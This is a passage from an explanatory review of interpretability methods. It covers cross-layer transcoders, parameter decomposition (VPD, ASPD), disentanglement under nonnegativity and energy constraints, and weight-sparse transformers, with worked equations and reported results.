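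The study also inserted the dictionaries at every layer of GPT-2 Large. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, rose by 6.8%, compared with 11.8% for ordinary transcoders. A 6.8% rise means the probability of the right token typically fell by about 6%. The damage looks far smaller than in the sequential ReSAE tests, but according to the study, these figures do not measure how well a continuous chain of transcoders would work.

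The equations suggest one reason such a chain would struggle. The encoder reads the stream at one token, but the next layer's activations also depend on information that attention brings from other tokens. The latents can predict that information only if it can be inferred from the current token. Sparse-to-sparse learning therefore describes how features at one token lead to features at the same token, and relies on the original model to move information between tokens.

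### The cost of depth

The number of weights in a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of layers. A crosscoder has as many weights as a set of SAEs, one per layer, that each have the same number of latents as the crosscoder. A cross-layer transcoder grows faster because every layer needs a decoder for itself and for each later layer. For a network with $L$ layers, it needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, which is 136 for 16 layers and 528 for 32.

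Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. With 65,536 latents per layer, each encoder or decoder has about 134 million weights. The 16 encoders and 136 decoders together have about 20 billion, compared with roughly one billion in the model itself. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same number of latents, would need about 4.3 billion. With twice as many layers, the cross-layer transcoder would need about 75 billion weights and the separate transcoders about 8.6 billion.

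Training time need not rise as steeply, because few latents are active on any token and a program can look up only the decoder directions it needs. Training the Llama transcoder on 300 million tokens of text took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the storage needed for that text's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

The sparse-to-sparse study compared training times on a single A100 processor.

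| Training time in hours | SAE | Sparse-to-sparse | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 7.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.2 | 12.3 | 34.4 |

Cross-layer transcoders took about three to four times as long to train as SAEs. The ratio was lowest for GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and is the deepest of the three models, so the number of decoders alone does not determine training time. Memory use is harder to reduce, because the unused decoder directions still have to be stored. Draye and colleagues therefore divide the latents among several processors, but they still list the resources needed to train and analyse cross-layer transcoders among the method's main limitations.

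## Can the weights of the whole network be decomposed instead?

Sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and transcoders all start from activations, which change with every input. A network's weights are fixed after training and determine how each layer turns its input into its output. Some researchers have therefore tried to decompose the weights, to learn what a layer does rather than what it represents. This could also avoid a weakness of transcoders, which may reproduce a layer's output by different steps from those the layer uses.

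### One path per class

*Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) was an early attempt to decompose a whole network. Hu and co-workers split trained image classifiers into sub-networks, one for each class. Each sub-network is a path through all the layers, from the image to the label, made up of the existing units that the class depends on.

They found that deeper layers do not always represent higher-level properties, which adds to doubts about a fixed order of concepts. The paths also helped explain errors, because misclassified images often followed paths similar to the correct ones.

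Paths cover every layer, but they describe each layer only in terms of the final classes. A path for "bedroom" shows which units help to recognise bedrooms, but not which of them detect beds or lamps. A polysemantic neuron, such as the one that fires for both dining tables and Greek-style buildings, could also belong to two paths, and neither would separate its two roles.

### Components that add up to the weights

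Parameter decomposition can separate such roles, because it divides the weights without treating neurons as units. It takes the full list of a network's weights, $\theta$, and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length:

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_C$$

Each $\theta_c$ is a parameter component. A list of numbers can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. It assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few components. Some weights can have no effect on a given input. For instance, a matrix that responds to a single direction in latent space outputs zero when the activations are perpendicular to that direction.

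Braun and co-workers introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. The components take up a lot of memory because each one contains one number for every weight in the network. A thousand components for a network with 67 million weights would require 67 billion numbers.

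Stochastic parameter decomposition followed later that year and needed less computation because it split each weight matrix into simpler pieces. It also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test, which removes random amounts of the supposedly unused pieces and checks whether the output changes. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Researchers applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a full language model.

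### Rank-one pieces and their importance

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took that step with adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviate to VPD. The method writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l = \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^{\top} + \Delta^l$$

Each term in the sum is a piece that reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$. Suppose a piece has $V = (1, 1)$ and $U = (2, 0)$. For activations of $(3, 1)$, it reads $3 + 1 = 4$ and writes $4 \times (2, 0) = (8, 0)$. For activations of $(3, -3)$, it reads 0 and writes nothing, so the piece is inactive on that input.

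Such a piece has rank one, so its output always lies along a single direction. Storing a piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the whole matrix. There can be more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta^l$ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents, because a full parameter component may combine several of them from different matrices. They devised a way to group the pieces but rarely used it, so most of their findings concern pieces of single matrices. The grouping depends on which pieces matter at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different tokens, as the parts of attention often do.

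A separate network then gives each piece a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing some or all of the piece should not change the model's output, and a value of 1 means that the piece has to stay. The network takes as input the model's activations at every layer and every token, including later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model in the study. The importance values therefore come from a large, uninterpreted network, although researchers can test them by removing pieces.

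### Random and adversarial masks

During training, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the whole piece and 0 removes it. The importance value sets the lowest mask the piece can receive:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

If $g$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever the value of $r$. If $g$ is 0, the mask can take any value. If $g$ is 0.4 and $r$ is 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The remainder $\Delta^l$ always has an importance of 0, so the model should also work without it.

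The method runs the model with these masked weights and compares its predictions with those of the original. It measures the difference by the KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability with the masks in place. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If the original gives two tokens 50% each and the masked model gives them 95% and 5%, the divergence is 0.83.

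Testing every combination of masks would take too long, so VPD uses random and adversarial masks. For random masks, it draws values of $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, it adjusts the values of $r$ by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible. The earlier stochastic method used only random masks.

### Pieces that cancel

VPD requires the output to survive every combination of removals, and not just the removal of all the unimportant pieces together. The difference matters when two pieces cancel. Suppose that the rest of the network gives the right token a score of 2, piece A adds 3 to it, and piece B subtracts 3. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the score is

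$$2 + 3m_A - 3m_B$$

The score is 2 whether both pieces are in place or both are removed. Removing only A lowers it to $-1$, and removing only B raises it to 5. A method that tested only joint removal could give both pieces an importance of 0, even though the network runs both on this input. That would fail VPD's requirement, because an importance of 0 allows A to be removed while B stays in place. Marking only A as important would also fail, because B could still be removed, so both pieces have to count as important.

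Random masks would often catch this, because $m_A$ and $m_B$ usually differ. They are much less effective when many small effects can add up. If there are 100 such pairs, in which the two pieces contribute $+0.03$ and $-0.03$, random masks typically shift the total score by about 0.12, which could easily go unnoticed. Removing every positive piece and keeping every negative one lowers the score by 3. A random search would almost never try that combination, but gradient ascent can move straight towards it.

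### The five loss terms

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\text{remainder}}$$

$L_{\text{adversarial}}$ and $L_{\text{random}}$ are the divergences under the two kinds of mask. With these losses alone, the method could mark every piece as important, so that no mask could remove anything. $L_{\text{importance}}$ prevents this by penalising the sum of $|g|^p$ over all pieces, averaged over tokens. When $p$ is below 1, the penalty is smaller for a few large values than for many small ones with the same total. With $p = 0.5$, one piece with an importance of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four pieces with an importance of 0.25 each add 2 in total.

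$L_{\text{frequency}}$ discourages pieces that combine unrelated mechanisms. Two such mechanisms can share a piece if, for example, they write to the same direction. Suppose each mechanism matters on 100 tokens in a batch, and never on the same token as the other. Their total importance is 200 whether they share a piece or not, so $L_{\text{importance}}$ is the same either way. The frequency term multiplies each importance value by the logarithm of one plus the piece's total importance in the batch. It comes to $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$ for a shared piece and $200 \log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$ in total for two separate pieces.

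$L_{\text{remainder}}$ penalises the squared size of $\Delta^l$, so that the remainder doesn't hold computations that belong in the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim these are the best choices. They lack a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and some of their pieces still seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when the activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

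### A four-layer language model

They applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a large collection of text. Each layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, making 24 in total. VPD split these into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each token. The last layer accounted for 92 of them and the second layer for only 19.

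This decomposition jointly covers every attention and MLP matrix in the network, which no earlier parameter decomposition of a language model had done. But it omits the embedding table, which turns tokens into activations and activations back into predictions. Because the model is small, the table holds a large share of its weights, about 39 million of 67 million.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces alone, without the remainder.

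| Pieces kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The "pretraining compute recovered" measure compares the decomposed model with earlier stages of the original. A figure of 10% means that the original model reached the same loss after 10% of its training computation. Late in training, a lot of computation lowers the loss only slightly, so this measure is much more sensitive than the loss. For example, using all the pieces without the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01, but this is equivalent to losing 18% of the training computation.

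The rows that keep only important pieces are the best guide to the short explanations VPD aims for. A loss of 2.94 means the probability of the right token has typically fallen by about a fifth. Random masks do better in part because they leave many supposedly unimportant pieces partly on.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the result for a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million latents and replaced a single layer of GPT-4. That replacement recovered 10% of pretraining compute, while VPD recovered 8–27% with every layer decomposed. They caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently for their size. The upper end of the range also favors VPD, because it comes from random masks, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses only its active latents. When VPD uses only the important pieces, the two results are about equal. That is still impressive for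 a whole network, but GPT-4 is much larger, and the comparison doesn't show how VPD would perform on it.

### How robust are the importance values?

If the importance values were exactly right, no combination of unimportant pieces could affect the output. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversarial search more steps than usual. They also made it find one set of $r$ values for a batch of 128 texts, so it could not tailor the masks to each text.

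| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At 20 steps, the divergence is as large as in the example where 50–50 predictions become 95–5. At 160 steps, the masked model's predictions are almost unrelated to the original's. Many pieces marked as unimportant are therefore unimportant only when the combination of pieces to mask isn't chosen carefully.

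Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. Circuits that an input doesn't need still produce faint interference, and a thorough search can find ways to add this up until it changes the output. They do not know how much robustness is enough, but as one practical answer they suggest requiring robustness to the removals a researcher might plausibly make.

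### Comparison with transcoders

They also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, then replaced all four MLP blocks at once. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder. This held whether they counted active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP block, or the total number of weights in those pieces.

The comparison gives VPD an advantage because it is trained to preserve the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to reproduce each block's output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD's overall advantage disappeared, although its performance still held up better than the transcoders' on objectives the methods weren't trained on. VPD therefore seems a reasonable alternative to transcoders in this model, but the evidence doesn't show that decomposing weights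 gives a more accurate sparse account.

An intruder test measured how easy the pieces were to interpret. A language model saw several inputs on which a piece was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Pieces with an importance above 0.1 scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. Without that cutoff, VPD's pieces scored much lower.

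### Does VPD avoid feature splitting?

VPD's strict test should discourage feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with ten near-copies, each strong enough to do the job alone, and marked a different copy as important in each context. The model would work if only the important copy were on. But the masks can also leave the other nine on, and then the output would be ten times too strong.

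The same argument rules out a more extreme decomposition, in which every training input has its own component that produces the right answer. This would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with between half and four times the original number of pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. This total is lower than the earlier 10,000 because they counted pieces in use differently. In transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, nearly all the latents were in use, and a further check indicated that the larger transcoders were splitting features.

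This improves on dictionaries whose contents depend on their size. The evidence comes from one published model, although the researchers say they saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed. Even when the number of pieces is stable, a single piece can have more than one meaning. One piece in the first layer responded both to words about women and to various scientific contexts.

VPD separates mechanisms by the inputs on which they matter, so it can't easily separate two mechanisms in the same matrix that are both needed on almost every token. A mechanism that is always active can still get its own piece, as long as the others in the matrix are not always active too.

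### Attention across several heads

VPD treats attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices, so it can break down the attention scores that circuit tracing holds fixed. Each of a layer's several attention heads scores a pair of tokens by comparing a query from the later token with a key from the earlier one. If $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the activations at those tokens, the score is

$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_c^{\top}x_t)\,(U_c^{\top}U_{c'})\,(V_{c'}^{\top}x_s)$$

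where $c$ runs over the pieces of the query matrix and $c'$ over the pieces of the key matrix. (The formula leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens.) Each term belongs to one pair of pieces, so an analyst can see which pairs led one token to attend to another. The sparse attention units in the chess study could not show this.

In the second layer, one query piece was important on 97% of tokens and one key piece on almost 100%. Together, they made several heads attend to the most recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect. This is good evidence that the mechanism is spread across heads and that studying one head at a time would show only part of it.

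Another pair directed attention to punctuation and line breaks. A more specific query piece responded to verbs like "is" and "seems", and combined with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "it is" and "there is". This combination sometimes linked a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for these two mechanisms is weaker because it comes mainly from inspecting the scores rather than removing pieces.

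Bushnaq and colleagues think this may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention that spans several heads. The formula supports this claim for attention scores, since it accounts for all of them. But they studied only a few mechanisms, mostly in one layer, and did not establish how later layers use the information these mechanisms move.

### Tracing one prediction through all four layers

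To connect pieces in different layers, the researchers built attribution graphs like those for transcoders. In one example, given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction, using both random and adversarial masks. The resulting graph had 150 pieces.

Two of its main pathways are fairly easy to follow. One carries the information that "princess" is female from the first layer's MLP block to the last layer's attention, which passes it to the next token. Removing the last piece on this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns.

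When the researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, they got a graph with six pieces, which lay almost entirely on these two pathways. Running those six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger graph. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they leave out much of what affects the prediction, including pathways that favour other words.

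The larger graph is still incomplete. It shows how strongly one piece affects another on this prompt, but not the nonlinear function that connects them, so nobody could use it to compute the output without the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

The researchers also tested whether they could change the model by editing one piece. They chose a piece that responds to the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes to so that the model would predict "o", the mouth of a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning caused less disruption near emoticons but more in other text. They picked this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how easily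 other behaviours could be edited.

### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that VPD does not scale to larger models, and propose activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) as an alternative. They suggest that one problem is VPD's reliance on the final output. In a deep network, a piece's effect has to pass through many later layers before training can detect it.

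ASPD instead learns from the output of the matrix itself. If $x_t$ is the matrix's input at token $t$, its reconstructed output is

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^{\top}x_t)\,u_c$$

where $v_c$ and $u_c$ are the directions that piece $c$ reads from and writes to, and $g_{t,c}$ is either 0 or 1. A sparse list of latents controls these switches, with one latent for each piece. The same latents also have to rebuild the residual stream, as in a sparse autoencoder. Training minimises both reconstruction errors, so each piece of the weights comes with a feature that describes when it is active.

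The main result covers only one matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. It is the attention output matrix in layer 17, one of the model's 252 attention and MLP matrices (seven in each of 36 layers). The tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B also used one matrix each. The table gives scores on the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20.

| Intruder score | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
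|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD did little better than guessing on the two larger models, which is a serious reason to doubt that it will scale. But Cao and colleagues applied it to isolated matrices and used a smaller network to predict importance, unlike in the test where VPD worked well. Removing part of one matrix in a 36-layer model may barely affect the output, so decomposing all the matrices together might give VPD more to learn from, though nobody has yet shown this at that scale.

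Cao and colleagues also deleted ASPD pieces from the Qwen matrix to try to change one chosen feature. These edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. Even so, only about 5% of the total change in features fell on the chosen one.

ASPD gets its scores by dropping two of VPD's main requirements. Its pieces do not have to add up to the original weights, and the model does not have to keep working when arbitrary pieces are removed. A transcoder for one matrix is a special case of the method, which brings ASPD closer to the substitutes that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid. When Cao and colleagues added a version of the removal test to that transcoder, its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.22. They used only random masks, and they accept that the test may still help prevent feature splitting and make pieces independent.

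ASPD decomposed one whole network, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 72 attention and MLP matrices. It split each matrix into 6,144 pieces, or 442,368 in total, with an average of 32 per matrix active on each token. About 2,300 pieces are therefore active per token across the network, compared with 205 for VPD in its four-layer model.

They used this decomposition to study how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads detect the repeated name and steer the model towards "Mary". ASPD found pieces that matched many of these roles, without labels for them, and showed how pieces in one head feed pieces in later heads. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head that helps the model avoid repeating "John". Other pieces were coarser than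 expected or hard to tell apart. For example, one responded to any token after a name, although the task seemed to require a piece specific to "John".

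## Can a network be trained so that every layer is interpretable?

Most of the methods described so far look for a readable description of a trained network. A short description may not exist, because ordinary training rewards only accurate outputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that circuits built from substitutes such as transcoders may reflect the analyst's choice of substitute as well as the network's mechanisms. A constraint applied during training could avoid both problems, because the analyst would then read the network itself.

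Constraining a network to make it interpretable limits what it can learn, which may lower accuracy or require more computation. A constraint can also make each neuron simpler without making the whole network simpler, because an analyst has more neurons to follow. For example, if each neuron can read only two inputs, a network can still combine eight inputs, but it needs seven neurons in three layers to do so.

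### Why nonnegative neurons might specialise

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) suggests that two fairly ordinary constraints from neuroscience are enough to make neurons specialise: a neuron's activity cannot be negative, and activity uses energy. The paper calls a layer disentangled if each neuron responds to at most one of the factors behind the data. Several neurons can share a factor, so four identical neurons that respond only to lamps would meet this definition but fail the constraint that Rudin and colleagues proposed.

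The theory starts with independent factors $e_1, \dots, e_k$, each with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and values between $-a$ and $a$. The neurons' activations are

$$z = Me + b, \qquad z_j \ge 0$$

where $M_{jk}$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds to factor $k$, and $b$ is a list of constants. Each constant must be large enough to keep its neuron from going negative when all the factors push it down at once. With the smallest constants that achieve this, the average energy is

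$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \sigma^2\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}^2 + a^2\sum_j\Big(\sum_k |M_{jk}|\Big)^2$$

The first term is the total variance of the activations, which is fixed in the theorem so that switching the neurons off cannot reduce the energy. The second term is the energy due to the constants, and it is smallest when each neuron responds to only one factor.

Suppose two factors vary uniformly between $-1$ and 1. One neuron computes $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ and another computes $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$. Each can fall as low as $-1.4$, so each needs an added constant of 1.4 to keep its activity from going negative, and the average energy is 4.59. If each neuron responds to a single factor instead, it needs a constant of only 1, and the average energy falls to 2.67. If negative activity were allowed, neither arrangement would need constants, and both would have an average energy of 0.67.

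Whittington and colleagues extend the result to a layer that never receives the factors separately. Its activations must predict data in which the factors are mixed, using readout weights of a fixed total size. Without this limit, the layer could save energy by shrinking its activity and enlarging the weights to compensate. The most efficient layer is again disentangled if the mixing maps the factors to perpendicular directions of equal length.

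Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof of this extension. The corrected version adds the assumption that activations are a linear function of the factors, and gives a counterexample showing why the assumption is necessary. Let $u = (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (e_1-e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and let four neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $u$, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives $v$, so a linear readout can recover both factors exactly. Every neuron mixes the two factors, yet the energy is half that of the best linear arrangement.

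Four neurons that compute the positive and negative parts of $e_1$ and $e_2$ would use the same energy as the mixed ones, so in this example the penalty does not favor ReLU neurons that respond to a single factor. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks in general, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### When all the layers disentangle

Whittington and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 neurons each, and penalised activity and weights in every layer. The inputs were mixtures of six independent factors, and the targets were weighted sums of the same factors. All five layers became disentangled.

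This is one of the few results in which every layer separates the factors, but it depends heavily on the data. When the researchers cubed each input and kept the targets the same, the early layers had neurons that mixed factors, and only the later layers separated them. They suggest that a layer separates the factors once its activations are close to a linear function of them. The early layers cannot reach that point while they are still undoing the cubing. With the original data, no layer had to compute anything nonlinear, but deep networks are mainly used for tasks that require nonlinear computation.

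The theory also requires the factors to be independent, with at least one neuron for each. Photographs of rooms violate independence because objects such as beds and lamps tend to appear together. In a simulated navigation task, different neurons represented an animal's location and the positions of objects when the objects moved between trials. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the location neurons shifted their responses towards them. Because the theory requires at least one neuron per factor, it does not address superposition.

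A sparsity penalty, by contrast, failed to separate independent factors that vary on every input, though it did separate six categories of which only one was present at a time. This fits the earlier point that sparse autoencoders rely on features being absent from most inputs.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the connections between neurons instead. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels of the residual stream.

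After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the number of surviving weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit on nonzero weights applies to every layer, including the table that turns tokens into activations. The procedure also allows only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at each point where a component reads or writes.

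Sparse weights also make the axes of the residual stream special, unlike in an ordinary transformer. Rotating a sparse network's stream would spread each connection over many channels, so the weights would no longer be sparse.

The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction for the next token using only the current one. The table captures patterns such as the tendency of one symbol to follow another, which the sparse layers would otherwise have to memorise. The table takes on some of the model's complexity, but it is very simple to interpret.

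### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to single channels of the residual stream. Its edges are nonzero weights.

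To find the circuit, they give each node $i$ a switch that depends on a trainable number $\tau_i$. The switch $H(\tau_i)$ is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node kept. A node that goes is frozen at its average activation over the training text. The search usually aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

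At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit's nodes in the full model severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes are necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges, 32 of which are not part of this explanation. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

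Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists. If two of the first 10 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2, but 30 more tokens without brackets reduce it to 0.05, which is below the 0.1 average for a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens.

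The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had predicted the failure from the circuit, which is better evidence for their explanation than a low task loss. But their description of the circuit is incomplete, because they simplified it by hand and left out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 edges.

The researchers interpreted three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes carried information in the strength of their activation. In the bracket model, for instance, one node had three distinct activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

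### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights leave those blocks mostly zeros. On an H100, the units designed for dense blocks can perform about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip.

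At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser makes the model's circuits smaller but its predictions of code worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller, because the connections can be arranged in more ways. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

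They think such networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they do not expect to train a leading model this way. For language models, this loss of efficiency is a far greater drawback than the small changes in accuracy that Chen and colleagues found when they whitened one layer of an image classifier.

### Are the circuits faithful?

A small circuit that performs a task may not work the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories, using tasks such as predicting the pronoun that matches a name. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable.

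Drori then reports four reasons to doubt the pruned circuits. The search reached a low loss even on a nonsense task, so a low loss alone does not show that it found a mechanism the model normally uses. Some attention patterns that matter in the full model were missing from the pruned one. Nodes could play different roles in the two models, and the pruned circuits did not always generalise to new inputs as the full model did.

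In the earlier test, switching off the circuit damaged the full model. This shows that the model depends on those nodes, but not that they do the same thing there as in the circuit, so it does not resolve these objections. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. They found it much harder to pass a stricter version, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its value on some other text. The bracket experiment avoids part of the problem because it tested a prediction on the full model, but it covers only one circuit.

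Sparse weights do not guarantee simple computation in other networks either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds that pruning a vision transformer makes its weights, but not its computation, more modular. Pruning a network is different from training it to be sparse, so this result doesn't contradict the finding of smaller circuits in OpenAI's models. But it suggests that counting connections is a poor substitute for checking what the network computes.

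### How many weights have a verified meaning?

Circuits explain only chosen tasks, so they don't show how much of the whole model a person could understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP blocks of four models, including one of OpenAI's sparse models and two models, one sparse and one dense, that Drori had trained with the same architecture.

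For each weight, they set it to zero and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

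where $CE_0$ is the loss of the original model, $CE_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $CE_f$ the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds. They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not hold. A good rule has a recovery near 1 in the first test and near 0 in the second.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.3409, the reverse figure is 0.1. A weight passes if the recovery is at least 0.75, the reverse figure is at most 0.25, and the rule holds on no more than half of the text. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

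| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the strictest test because a weight's average score must pass reliably over ten separate samples. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one had about six times as many weights with a reliable rule. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

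Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most weights in sparse models are interpretable, because a weight of zero does nothing and needs no explanation. About 99% of the weights in the OpenAI model are zero, so counting them would put the interpretable share above 99%. The interpretable share of the nonzero weights is more informative, and 85% of those weights have no verified rule.

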